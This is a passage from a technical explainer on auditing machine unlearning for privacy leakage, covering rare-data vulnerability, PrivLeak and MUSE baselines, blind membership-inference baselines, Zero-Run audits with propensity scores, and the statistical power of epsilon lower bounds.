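In the default test, about 55% of the forget set was vulnerable, far more than in a random sample. But when Naderloui and colleagues cut the share to 5% and retuned SCRUB, the rate for the canaries on CIFAR-10 was still 8.7%. They suspect that batching causes the problem, because each update averages the changes needed for different pictures, and the average is too weak for the pictures the model memorised most. When they grouped pictures with similar memorisation into the same batches, the true-positive rate for SCRUB dropped to 3%. This supports their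 explanation, but a developer would need a practical way to measure memorisation before grouping pictures this way.

The average accuracy on the retain set hid a related harm to its vulnerable images. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, the models produced by the four methods still classified 94% to 98% of the retain set correctly. On the vulnerable images in that set, the models' accuracy averaged 64.7%, compared with 96.2% for the retrained model.

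### Emails with rare area codes

Language models have the same problem with rare personal data. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) studied emails from Enron. "Minority" here means any group that is rare in the data, whether or not it is a social minority. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while 484, for Allentown in Pennsylvania, appears once. A random forget set will almost never include an email with such a rare code.

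Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 examples and Llama-2 7B on 50,000, then removed a forget set that was 1% the size of the training set. They built the forget set in three ways:

- **Random:** emails drawn at random from those that contain a phone number.
- **Canary:** the same emails with every area code changed to the rarest one.
- **Minority:** real emails with the rarest area codes.

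The canary set isolates the effect of the area code because nothing else in the emails changes. The minority set measures how much worse the leakage is for real rare emails, which may also differ in other ways. The score was PrivLeak, but with the opposite sign from *MUSE*, so a positive value means under-unlearning. These are the GPT-2 results for an attack based on the loss:

| Method | Random | Canary | Minority |
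|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Retraining only the last three layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Langevin unlearning (adds noise) | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |
| Random labels | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent with retain training) | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.327 |
| Fine-tuning only the last three layers | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.337 |

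Every method leaked more on the canary and minority sets than on the random one. Retraining the last three layers looked by far the best on random emails, but its leakage score was more than four times as high on minority emails, where it almost matched gradient ascent's. Across all seven methods and three attacks on GPT-2, the canary or minority set leaked at least 20% more than the random set in 38 of 42 comparisons. Much of the difference existed before unlearning, when the minority score was already 79% higher, so the methods mostly failed to remove an inequality that training had created.

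The pattern was less regular for Llama-2. Gradient ascent and random labels overshot on the phone-number emails, usually by less on the minority emails than on the random ones. With the loss attack, gradient ascent scored −0.562 on random emails and −0.464 on minority emails. Wei and colleagues compare absolute values, so the random set appears to overstate the leakage here. But in the European Court of Human Rights data, where the rare feature was the year of a judgment, gradient ascent overshot far more on the minority set (−0.624) than on the random one (−0.046).

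One GPT-2 result shows how opposite errors could cancel in an average score. When the rare feature was an email domain, gradient ascent scored −0.279 on the random set and +0.739 on the minority set. Unlearning had gone too far on ordinary emails and not far enough on rare ones. The two scores come from separate runs, but a forget set that mixed both kinds of email could average near zero.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because the GPT-2 forget sets had only 100 emails each and the random seed was fixed. All the methods and attacks also used the same few sets, so the 42 comparisons aren't independent. The canary set gives the same rare area code to all 100 emails, so a model can learn the code from the group, but it can't do this for someone whose code appears only once. PrivLeak can also inflate the minority scores because it divides by the retrained model's AUC, and a smaller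 AUC gives a larger score. For rare email domains, one score was 1.468 before any unlearning. Since no AUC can exceed 1, the retrained model's AUC must have been about 0.41 or lower.

Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the largest leakage of the three cases. By that measure, Langevin unlearning had the best balance between privacy and the model's usefulness. But it also adds noise during the original training, so some of its advantage may come from the original model memorising less.

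### Average and worst-case claims

A person who asks for erasure gains nothing from the good protection of 999 other records if their own medical record remains detectable. Grimes and colleagues object to averaging because, they argue, people without a strict guarantee will care mainly about the worst outcome for themselves. An unlearning competition at NeurIPS 2023 estimated a separate ε for each forgotten example and averaged the estimates into one score, whereas Grimes and colleagues keep the whole distribution.

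Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, argue more generally that an average-case guarantee can fail for anyone unusual, because it assumes that people's data comes from some typical distribution. They imagine publishing the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19. If the average is over a billion dollars, readers can guess that Jeff Bezos is ill. Such a guarantee also assumes that the attacker knows little about individuals. That may stop being true if the attacker learns more later, and a leak cannot be undone.

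A low score for one person can also become outdated. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) found that removing some examples can make others vulnerable to membership inference, even if they were safe before. A developer who skipped unlearning for a record because an attack couldn't detect it might find the record exposed after the next round of erasure requests. Someone could even expose another person's record by choosing which of their own to have erased.

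Still, an average is the right measure for some claims. Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a model still benefits from its 10,000 articles as a whole. If unlearning has left the loss on each article 0.02 lower on average than retraining would, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, no attack based on them could reveal much about a single article. But the standard error of the average is 0.5 / √10,000 = 0.005, so the average difference is four standard errors from zero. A test of the most exposed article could easily miss this effect. A regulator who needs to estimate how many people a leak affects also needs a rate for the whole forget set. Steinke and Ullman themselves accept that average-case definitions may be useful in specific applications.

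Worst-case tests can also exaggerate the ordinary risk. A deliberately mislabelled picture is much easier to detect than most real ones, and a 99.9% detection rate for the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 picture doesn't measure the risk to a typical picture. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* therefore uses canaries to approximate the most vulnerable example in natural data, instead of letting an adversary design the whole dataset. It avoids such datasets since people who choose a defence without a proof usually do so because they consider the extreme cases unrealistic.

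Publishing a score for every forgotten example would let readers work out both the average and the worst case. They would also need the same scores for a retrained model, because the highest of 1,000 scores will look alarming by chance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per example, an attack would flag about one of 1,000 examples even if the model had never seen any of them.

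## What if the forgotten data and the comparison data differed from the start?

Any score that compares the forget set with a holdout set assumes that a model trained on neither would perform equally well on both. A random split makes this true, apart from chance differences. If a coin flip decides which set each article joins, neither set will be systematically older, harder or more focused on football, so a large difference in loss must come from training or unlearning.

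Without a random split, a model's losses on the two sets can differ for reasons unrelated to training or unlearning. Suppose the forget set contains a newspaper's articles from 2022 and the holdout set contains its articles from 2024. The later articles mention ministers, products and wars that don't appear in the older text the model was trained on. Their losses would be higher even on a retrained model, so an auditor would mistake the lower losses on the forget set for a leak. Differences in topic or difficulty can have the same effect, since poems, for example, are harder to predict than weather reports, whichever the model was trained on.

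Researchers can split a benchmark at random, but real erasure requests aren't random. Guo and Cao (2026) point out in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* that requests cluster by user or group, such as the residents of one jurisdiction exercising a privacy right, or around sensitive topics. They study certified unlearning, which adds noise in proportion to a bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained models. Clustered deletions loosen that bound, so certified unlearning adds more noise and the model becomes less accurate.

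Leakage scores can also be distorted when deletion requests come mostly from one group. If every patient of one clinic requests erasure, the retrained model sees none of that clinic's notes. It will probably predict them less accurately than holdout notes from other clinics, so an auditor who expects an AUC of 0.5 will report overshoot in a model that is correct by definition.

The forget set can also be too easy. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK from profiles of invented professors. The forget document describes 72 professors, but 60 of them also appear, in different writing styles, in the four retained documents. The holdout set describes 120 other professors. They note that the forget and holdout sets need not match even after ideal unlearning, because a model retrained without the forget document still learns about the shared professors.

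Suppose, as an extreme case, that every shared profile scores as more familiar than every holdout profile under the retrained model, and that the 12 unique ones score like holdout profiles. With the AUC oriented as in *MUSE*, so that it rises with forgetting, the target set by the retrained model would be (12 / 72) × 0.5 = 0.083. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.5 would then have a PrivLeak of +500%, which means it badly overshot the target, yet it would look perfect to anyone who ignored the baseline.

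### Classifiers that never see the model

An auditor can test for a mismatch by trying to tell the two sets apart without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this for eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership inference attacks. These datasets contain "members", which were in some large model's training data, and "non-members", which were not. The dataset builders usually had no random holdout set, so they collected the non-members afterwards and tried to make them resemble the members.

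Das and colleagues used three simple methods. One extracts the dates mentioned in a text and guesses "member" if they are all early enough. Another trains a classifier on which words appear, using 80% of the examples, and tests it on the other 20%. The third looks for rare words or short phrases that occur much more often in members than in non-members. On every dataset, at least one of these blind methods beat the best published attack, although the attack had access to a trained model:

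| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv (research papers) | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
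| arXiv, one month against the next | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (books) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The flaw is plainest in WikiMIA, where the members are pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. Using the dates alone identified 52.3% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, more than the best attack did.

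Narrowing the gap in time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One dataset compares research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline, so these terms identify non-members. Words that identify members were much weaker signals, and the blind method identified only 2.7% of members, but the best attack identified only 2.5%.

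Filtering the comparison data can fail too. The LAION-MI dataset uses foreign captions translated into English as non-members, keeping only a subset that a classifier found hard to tell from the members on average. Individual characters, including stray Russian letters, were still enough to pick out some of the unusual captions. An auditor who checks only that the two sets match on average can miss these captions, just as an average leakage score can miss a few exposed people.

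An attack may have learned something from the model even if a blind method beats it. On three of the datasets the margin was less than one percentage point, and the attack may have used both the model's memory and differences between the texts, but nobody can tell how much it relied on each. Das and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about leakage from such evaluations, and recommend testing attacks on models with a clear split between training and test data.

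This matters for PrivLeak because *MUSE* uses Min-K% Prob, which was the best published attack on BookMIA. Part of that attack's reputation therefore comes from a dataset where a word count does better. But Min-K% Prob clearly detects training on the news articles in *MUSE*, which were split at random. Its AUC was 0.001 for the original model and 0.47 for the retrained one, and the articles' dates can't explain that difference because both models were tested on the same articles. The random split also spreads the dates evenly over both sets, so the time-dependence mentioned in *GUARD* does little to explain *GUARD*'s high PrivLeak.

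A high blind score is a sign that the leakage score may be wrong, but it doesn't show how wrong. For example, articles about cricket and tennis are easy to tell apart by their vocabulary, but a model may predict both equally well. In that case, the difference in vocabulary would not affect an attack based only on the model's loss, but it would affect one that also learned from the words.

### How a mismatch can hide a leak

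In the newspaper example, the mismatch created a false alarm. It can also cancel a real leak. Suppose the losses in each set follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and unlearning has left a residual memory that lowers every forget loss by 0.5. The difference between a random forget loss and a random holdout loss has a standard deviation of √2, so, in the *MUSE* orientation,

AUC = Φ((average forget loss − average holdout loss) / √2),

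where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The leak is the same in every row of this table. Only the difficulty of the forget texts changes, relative to the holdout texts:

| Forget texts, before any training on them | Retrained AUC | Unlearned AUC | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.29 easier | 0.010 | 0.004 | −63% |
| Equally hard | 0.500 | 0.362 | −28% |
| 0.5 harder | 0.638 | 0.500 | −22% |
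| 3.29 harder | 0.990 | 0.976 | −1.4% |

When the forget texts are 0.5 harder, the residual memory exactly offsets the extra difficulty. The raw AUC is 0.5, so an auditor without a retrained model would report no leakage. PrivLeak is still −22%, because its formula compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. *MUSE* notes in a footnote that the retrained AUC is usually near 0.5, but that differences between the forget and holdout sets may shift it.

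The correction stops working when the mismatch is severe. In the last row, the retrained model already gives the forget text the higher loss in 99% of pairs. The residual memory reverses only 1.4% of the pairs, so PrivLeak is −1.4%, well inside the ±5% pass band. A leak of this size passes whenever the retrained AUC is above about 0.95.

Overshoot becomes undetectable at almost the same point. An AUC can't exceed 1, so with a baseline of 0.99 the highest possible PrivLeak is (1 − 0.99) / 0.99 = +1%. A model would pass even if it made every forgotten text look stranger than every holdout text. The same is true for any baseline above 1 / 1.05 = 0.952, because the highest possible PrivLeak is then below 5%.

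If the losses really do follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor can undo the compression by converting both AUCs back into distances:

difference in loss = √2 × (Φ⁻¹(unlearned AUC) − Φ⁻¹(retrained AUC)).

This gives −0.5 in every row of the table, but the estimate becomes unreliable near the ends of the scale, where it depends on a handful of unusual pairs. If a retrained model is available, it is simpler to leave out the holdout set and compare the unlearned and retrained models' losses on the same forget texts. TOFU's forget quality works this way, with truth ratios in place of losses, so a badly chosen holdout set can't affect it.

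### The missing baseline for the Harry Potter books

The *MUSE* paper gives the retrained model's AUC for the news articles but not for the Harry Potter corpus. It also doesn't explain the choice of holdout set, which it describes only as 0.6 million tokens of Harry Potter books. The forget set has 1.1 million tokens.

*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes the forget set as four Harry Potter books. The series has seven, so the holdout text probably comes from the other three. If so, the text was split by book rather than by random passage, and the two sets differ in plot, length and cast. Dolores Umbridge, for example, doesn't appear until the fifth book. A classifier given only the characters' names could probably sort many passages correctly without any language model's output.

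The published scores do put a ceiling on the baseline. Who's Harry Potter (WHP) scored +56.5%, so its AUC was 1.565 times the retrained model's. Since no AUC exceeds 1, the retrained model's can't be more than 1 / 1.565 = 0.639. Here is what the published scores would mean for three possible baselines:

| Model | PrivLeak | AUC if the baseline is 0.30 | AUC if it is 0.50 | AUC if it is 0.639 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
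| Original | −57.5% | 0.128 | 0.213 | 0.272 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.639 |
| Gradient ascent | −25.0% | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.479 |
| WHP | +56.5% | 0.470 | 0.783 | 1.000 |

The gradient-ascent row suggests that the baseline is near the ceiling. Unlearning destroyed the gradient-ascent model, so its AUC should be near 0.5, and only the highest of the three baselines gives such a value. With that baseline, the destroyed NPO model, at −24.3%, would have an AUC of 0.484. This evidence is not conclusive, because a broken model can still respond to superficial features of a text.

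If the baseline is near 0.639, the forget books are about 0.5 harder than the holdout books on the worked example's scale. A raw AUC of 0.5, which gives a PrivLeak of −22%, could then come from a model with some residual memory or from one that no longer distinguishes hard texts from easy ones. The correction assumes that the unlearned model responds to difficulty as the retrained one does, and a collapsed model doesn't. That may be why *MUSE* classifies the two destroyed models as under-unlearned on this corpus, although neither can reproduce a line of the books.

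The original model's score is also odd. The model could continue the forgotten passages almost word for word, scoring 99.8 out of 100 for reproduction, compared with 58.4 for the original news model. This much memorisation should push the AUC very close to 0, as it did for the news. Yet at a baseline of 0.5 or above, the forgotten passages looked stranger than the holdout passages in at least 21% of pairs.

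An AUC of 0.001 would require a baseline of about 0.002. Nearly every forget passage would then also have scored as more familiar than every holdout passage on the destroyed gradient-ascent model, which is hard to believe. More likely, many holdout passages scored about as familiar on the original model as passages it could recite. The holdout passages may overlap with its training data, or the attack may work poorly on this kind of text. Either problem would make every PrivLeak score on the corpus less reliable.

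Researchers still publish results on it. *GROM* reports a PrivLeak of −0.22, which is almost zero. That score corresponds to an AUC of 0.499 if the baseline is 0.5, or 0.638 if the baseline is 0.639. The same model scores 2.40 for reproducing the forgotten text, while the retrained model in *MUSE* scored 14.3, so by that measure the *GROM* model has forgotten more than retraining would explain.

*SAUL* (2026) reports a score of −16.66 ± 2.90 for its own method and −30.77 ± 5.41 for a competitor, BLUR. The destroyed models in *MUSE* score between these two. A third method scored −2.13 ± 3.89, so its average is within the passing band, but its stated spread extends outside it. Including the error bars improves on the original benchmark. Printing the retrained and unlearned AUCs beside each PrivLeak score would be another improvement, and would require no extra computation because the formula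 already uses both. Anyone who supplies a different holdout file, as the benchmark allows, would also need to recalculate the retrained AUC on that file.

### Auditing without a random split

Sometimes an auditor must test a model that a company has already trained, without a random holdout set or a retrained model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this using two fixed collections, known members and known non-members. The method measures leakage from training, not unlearning, but an auditor of an unlearned model has the same problem when the forget set replaces the members.

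Cebere and colleagues compare the situation to medical research. Ordinary privacy audits resemble randomised trials, because the auditor decides at random which examples enter the training data. A Zero-Run audit resembles an observational study, in which patients chose their own treatment. If the people who took a drug were younger, they may recover faster even if the drug does nothing. Similarly, an attack may pick out members, the examples in the training data, because they are older texts, even if the model reveals nothing. Cebere and colleagues imagine a model whose output is constant, so it can't leak. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, a careless audit would still find a privacy violation.

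Observational studies often correct for such differences with a propensity score, the probability that a patient with given characteristics received the treatment. Here it is π(*x*), the probability that an example with features *x* is a member, judged without the model. The evidence about membership then separates into two parts:

log-odds of membership = log(π / (1 − π)) + evidence from the model.

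The first part of the log-odds comes from the mismatch, and the second is leakage. Suppose 80 of every 100 texts with certain features are members. Anyone who guesses "member" for these texts will be right 80% of the time, so the mismatch contributes log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. If the model satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1, which limits how much one record can affect the result of training, leakage can add at most 1 to the log-odds. The best possible accuracy on these texts then rises from 80% to about 92%, and only that increase is due to the model.

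Cebere and colleagues offer two corrections. The global one treats the mismatch as a leak in its own right and subtracts the mismatch's largest value across all examples from the audit's estimate of ε. If every π lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the audit subtracts 1.39, so a lower bound of 2 on ε becomes 0.61. This is safe but overly cautious, because most examples may have a π near 0.5 and need hardly any correction.

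The pointwise correction discards guesses at random, with a probability set separately for each guess. To test whether ε is 0, the audit would keep a guess about a text with a π of 0.8 with probability 62.5%. Of the 80 correct guesses in every 100, it would keep about 50, as many as coin-flipping would have produced. It would always keep a guess about a text with a π of 0.5. The experiments use a stricter version, which keeps a guess with probability (1 − π) / π when π is above one half. This version keeps a quarter of the guesses at 0.8 and about 1% at 0.99. The sum of these probabilities over all examples is the effective sample size, the amount of evidence that remains.

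Nobody knows the true propensity scores, so the auditor estimates them with a classifier. The classifier must not use the audited model's losses or internal representations, because the auditor could then mistake real leakage for a difference between the datasets and subtract it. Cebere and colleagues used features from independent models, tried several classifiers, and repeated the calculation on 600 resampled datasets to allow for estimation error.

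They report leakage as μ. A μ of 0.5 means that telling whether the model was trained on a record is no easier than telling which of two bell curves a number came from, when both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 0.5 apart. The audit produces a lower bound on μ, with a target confidence of 95%. In a simulation where the true value was 2/3, the uncorrected bound rose above it as the mismatch grew, so the audit overstated the leakage. Both corrected bounds stayed valid. The global one soon became too weak to be useful, but the pointwise one remained informative under moderate mismatch.

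### Results on CIFAR-10 and WikiText-103

For the CIFAR-10 experiment, the non-members were artificial pictures. Cebere and colleagues first tried an existing image generator, but classifiers could tell its pictures from real ones with AUCs of about 0.92 to 0.98, although they looked realistic. They then built a generator that matched the real pictures more closely, and audited four versions of an image classifier after 100 epochs:

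| What was trained | Trainable parameters | Corrected lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Only a simple final layer | 20,500 | 0.03–0.08 |
| A larger final network | 16.8 million | 0.59–0.65 |
| The whole network, from pretrained weights | 66.9 million | 0.43–0.51 |
| The whole network, from scratch | 66.9 million | 0.58–0.62 |

The ranges cover four ways of estimating the propensity scores, and they are narrow enough that the main result holds for all four. Training only a simple final layer gave far less detectable leakage than the alternatives. That version could still leak a lot, because its low figure is only a lower bound.

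The text experiment used GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on the WikiText-103 collection of Wikipedia articles. The members were 64-token passages from the training data, and a separate copy of GPT-2 generated the non-members. Classifiers distinguished the two groups with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68, a moderate mismatch, and the correction kept about 60% to 70% of the sample.

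| Epoch | Lower bound on μ, uncorrected | Lower bound on μ, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.725 | 0.172–0.211 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.498–0.577 |
| 150 | 1.856 | 0.670–0.758 |

At epoch 37, the uncorrected bound was more than three times the corrected one. That difference overstates the false leakage, because the correction also discards evidence and so lowers the bound. The rise across epochs is more persuasive than any single value. The audit used the same passages each time, so the mismatch was constant and the rise must have come largely from the model memorising more.

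An auditor could use this design for unlearning by testing the same forget and holdout sets before and after. A change in the score would then reflect a change in the model. But it wouldn't show whether unlearning had removed enough of the forget set's influence, because that depends on the score of a model retrained without the forget set.

### When the sets barely overlap

The correction needs examples that could plausibly have belonged to either set. Cebere and colleagues tried to audit a model trained on the Enron emails, using emails from a spam-research collection as non-members. Classifiers could tell the two collections apart with an AUC of about 0.98. The audit would have shown strong leakage without a correction, but the corrected lower bound on leakage was 0.

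That zero is not evidence of privacy, because the audit could not isolate the model's contribution when almost everything an attack could learn about membership was obvious from the emails alone. Cebere and colleagues prove that this kind of audit is impossible if the two sets don't overlap at all.

If the auditor overestimates the mismatch, the corrected bound comes out too low, so any leak it still shows is real. That caution suits someone trying to prove a leak. A developer who wants to show that nothing leaks, however, has an incentive to exaggerate the mismatch, because doing so makes a zero easier to get. For a developer's zero, the distribution of propensity scores and the effective sample size therefore matter more than the bound itself. Cebere and colleagues recommend reporting both, and releasing the propensity model so that others can challenge it.

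An official test set can fail the same check. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, one test set is supposed to match the training set because both come from the same camera locations. Classifiers still separated the two with AUCs of up to 0.847, partly because the mix of animals and their distances from the camera differed. The effective sample size fell to 14%.

The same photographs also show that a holdout set can be too similar to the training data. The cameras take bursts of nearly identical pictures. If one frame is in the training set and the next is in the holdout set, both will be familiar to the model. Suppose a model has forgotten nothing, and 90% of the holdout pictures have a near-duplicate in the forget set and are just as familiar to the model as the forget-set pictures. The attack ranks every forget-set picture above the other 10% and ties on the rest, so its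 AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, where 1 would be a complete leak. A random split can cause this problem by scattering a burst across both sets. Email threads, repeated clinic visits and rewritten news stories pose the same risk.

An auditor can keep whole bursts or threads together when splitting the data, but this makes the two sets less alike. Cebere and colleagues suggest using non-members that the developer couldn't have had during training. This also prevents the developer from training on the test examples, but if the material didn't exist at the time, the two sets will again differ in date.

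## How much leakage could the audit have detected?

An audit can also return zero because it tested too few examples or too few models. An audit's power is the probability that it detects leakage of a given size when that leakage exists. A zero from an audit with little power is almost no evidence of privacy. The Zero-Run audit of the Enron emails is an example, because it could hardly have returned anything but zero.

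### What small samples can resolve

Suppose a tenth of the forget set leaks completely and the rest looks just like holdout data, so the true AUC is 0.55. When a score carries no information, the AUC measured on *n* forget and *n* holdout examples varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.41 / √*n*. An auditor who reports a leak whenever the AUC is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5 will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The same rule gives the audit this much power:

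| Examples in each set | Standard error | Chance of detecting an AUC of 0.55 | AUC detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 23% | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 97% | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | Nearly 100% | 0.51 |

With 100 examples in each set, the auditor would miss this leak about three times in four. The chance of detecting it also depends on the test. In this example, the ten highest scores would all belong to forget examples. Without a leak, that would happen less than once in 1,000 audits, so an auditor who checked the highest scores would probably notice.

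Measuring a low false-positive rate requires a large holdout set. With 100 holdout examples, the smallest nonzero rate an auditor can measure is 1%. If none of the 100 exceeds the threshold, the true false-positive rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no false positives is 0.97^100, or about 5%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 holdout examples with none above the threshold.

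Related examples provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) audited a model that matches pictures of the same person taken by different cameras. The forget set had 6,473 pictures but only 376 people, and pictures of one person tend to get similar scores. The researchers therefore estimated the uncertainty by resampling people instead of pictures, which gave an AUC interval of about ±0.022. Treating every picture as independent would have given about ±0.012.

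When Chen, Gao and colleagues audited only 50 of the people, the interval widened to ±0.046, and with five it widened to ±0.153. An attack on five people could still detect a model that had kept all their data, with an AUC of 0.926. But the researchers conclude that an audit of five people cannot detect a difference below about 0.3. Real erasure requests often name fewer than five people.

### The largest ε that a perfect attack can prove

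An audit of ε reports a lower bound, which is the largest ε that its evidence rules out with a stated confidence. The true ε may be higher. The number of trials limits how high this bound can be, even when the attack never makes a mistake.

Suppose an attacker examines *n* unlearned models and *n* retrained ones and labels all of them correctly. If the true error rate on one side were *u*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be (1 − *u*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 2.5% gives the highest error rate that the results leave open:

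*u* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

Using 2.5% on each side gives 95% confidence in both limits together. When δ is 0, the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning says that the true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate. The results guarantee only a true-positive rate of at least 1 − *u* and a false-positive rate of at most *u*, so the most they can prove is

ε ≥ ln((1 − *u*) / *u*), or 0 if that is negative.

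| Trials on each side, no errors | Highest plausible error rate *u* | Largest provable ε |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.2% | 0 |
| 10 | 30.8% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0037% | 10.2 |

Running ten times as many trials raises the ceiling by only about 2.3. With five trials on each side, even a perfect attack does not prove leakage, because an attacker guessing at random would get all five right on one side about 3% of the time.

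Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested, as a baseline, a pairwise audit that tries to tell which of two forget sets a model has unlearned. They report that with 10 runs its leakage estimate is zero even if the attack makes no errors. Their appendix gives the formula but not how the runs were divided between the two sets. Five runs for each set would give zero, as in their table, while ten for each would give 0.8.

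They also used the pairwise audit on simple models with 200,000 test points, and the bound stopped rising at about 10.2. They drew those points from bell curves fitted to 50 models of each kind, not from 200,000 trained models, so the stated confidence doesn't account for the possibility that the curves were wrong.

### An audit with thousands of guesses

The main audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues raises the ceiling by asking many questions about each model:

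1. Set aside a pool of data that the model may have to forget, and divide it into batches.
2. Pick half of the batches at random, train a model on them and the retain set, then unlearn them.
3. Give the unlearned model to an auditor, who guesses which batches were in the training data and may skip the hard ones.
4. Count the correct guesses, repeat with new random picks, and average.

The auditor never sees the original model, but knows the training and unlearning algorithms, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Only the random pick and any other randomness, such as added noise, are hidden. This auditor is a stronger adversary than usual, but the study's certified methods keep their guarantees against it. The auditor does 50 practice runs, then scores each batch much as LiRA does.

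A small case shows how correct guesses become a bound. There are 20 ways to pick three batches out of six. If unlearning satisfies ε with δ at 0, every unlearned model is within ε of the same retrained model, so any two of them are within 2ε of each other. The auditor can then name the right three batches with a probability of at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19).

An auditor can be right at most 5% of the time when ε is 0, 28% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. An auditor who is right much more often than 5% of the time therefore rules out small values of ε.

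For CIFAR-100, the pool was 4,500 pictures in batches of one, and the auditor made 3,000 guesses in each of ten runs. The pool was either a random sample or came from largely different classes than the retain set. The text data was dialogue from 300 Shakespearean roles. The pool held the lines of 33 roles, cut into 400 pieces, and the auditor guessed about 100 of them. These are the lower bounds on ε for four methods that had no valid guarantee in these tests:

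| Method | CIFAR-100, random pool | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Alternating ascent and retain training | 100.6 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then retain training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the forget set moved the weights, reverses that movement and adds noise. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, its certificate requires the loss to be convex, which a neural network's isn't. On the random pool, the method did worse than the three methods that come with no certificate.

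A zero or near-zero score here clearly applies only to one combination of method and data. Gradient ascent appears to leak almost nothing on Shakespeare but a lot on CIFAR-100. The alternating method's score fell from 100.6 to 0 when only the choice of pictures changed. On the separate classes, it rose back to 66 when the method took an ascent step in every fifth update instead of every second one.

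A large ε can reflect a modest advantage on each picture. The formula gives an ε of 142.5 for an auditor who was right about 71% of the time over 3,000 guesses, and a bound of 80 for one who was right about 66% of the time. An ε of 142.5 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10^62, but the definition covers the whole forget set at once, so small advantages on thousands of pictures add up. For one picture, being right 71% of the time means odds of about 2.5 to 1.

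By the same calculation, the 0.17 on Shakespeare corresponds to guessing correctly about 56% of the time. An average of 56% over ten runs is well above chance, although Sarmasarkar and colleagues call this result essentially undetectable. The Shakespeare audit returns exactly zero when guessing accuracy is about 54% or lower. The CIFAR-100 audit is more sensitive and returns zero only up to about 50.7%.

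### Zero for a method that is allowed to leak

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited two methods with valid certificates. One, model clipping, repeatedly shrinks the weights to a small size and adds noise, then trains on the retain set. The audit's bound on ε was about 0 at every setting, including one whose certificate permitted an ε of 100,000. A certificate that weak allows practically any leak, so it can't explain why the bound was about 0.

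One explanation is that the method does remove almost everything, but the proven bound is too loose to show it. At the weakest setting, each step limits the length of the weight vector to 0.225 and adds noise of 0.001 to every weight. The network has roughly 270,000 weights, so the noise has a total length of about 0.5, more than twice the limit on the weight vector. Training on the retain set afterwards is therefore close to training from scratch.

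The audit was also much weaker than the one for the uncertified methods. In each of 100 runs, the auditor had to name three of six batches of 750 pictures. Even if every answer had been right, the formula would have given a lower bound on ε of only 3.2. An average of 3.3 correct labels out of six, where chance gives 3, would still have given a bound of 0. The result therefore rules out no value of ε, whether 0.1 or 50.

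Results for gradient ascent show how much the batch size matters. The unlearning method and the pictures are the same in every row, and the last column follows from the paper's formula:

| Pictures per batch | Batches | Guesses per run | Lower bound on ε | Highest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 79.8 | 1,039 |
| 10 | 450 | 300 | 64.1 | 104 |
| 100 | 45 | 30 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
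| 500 | 9 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

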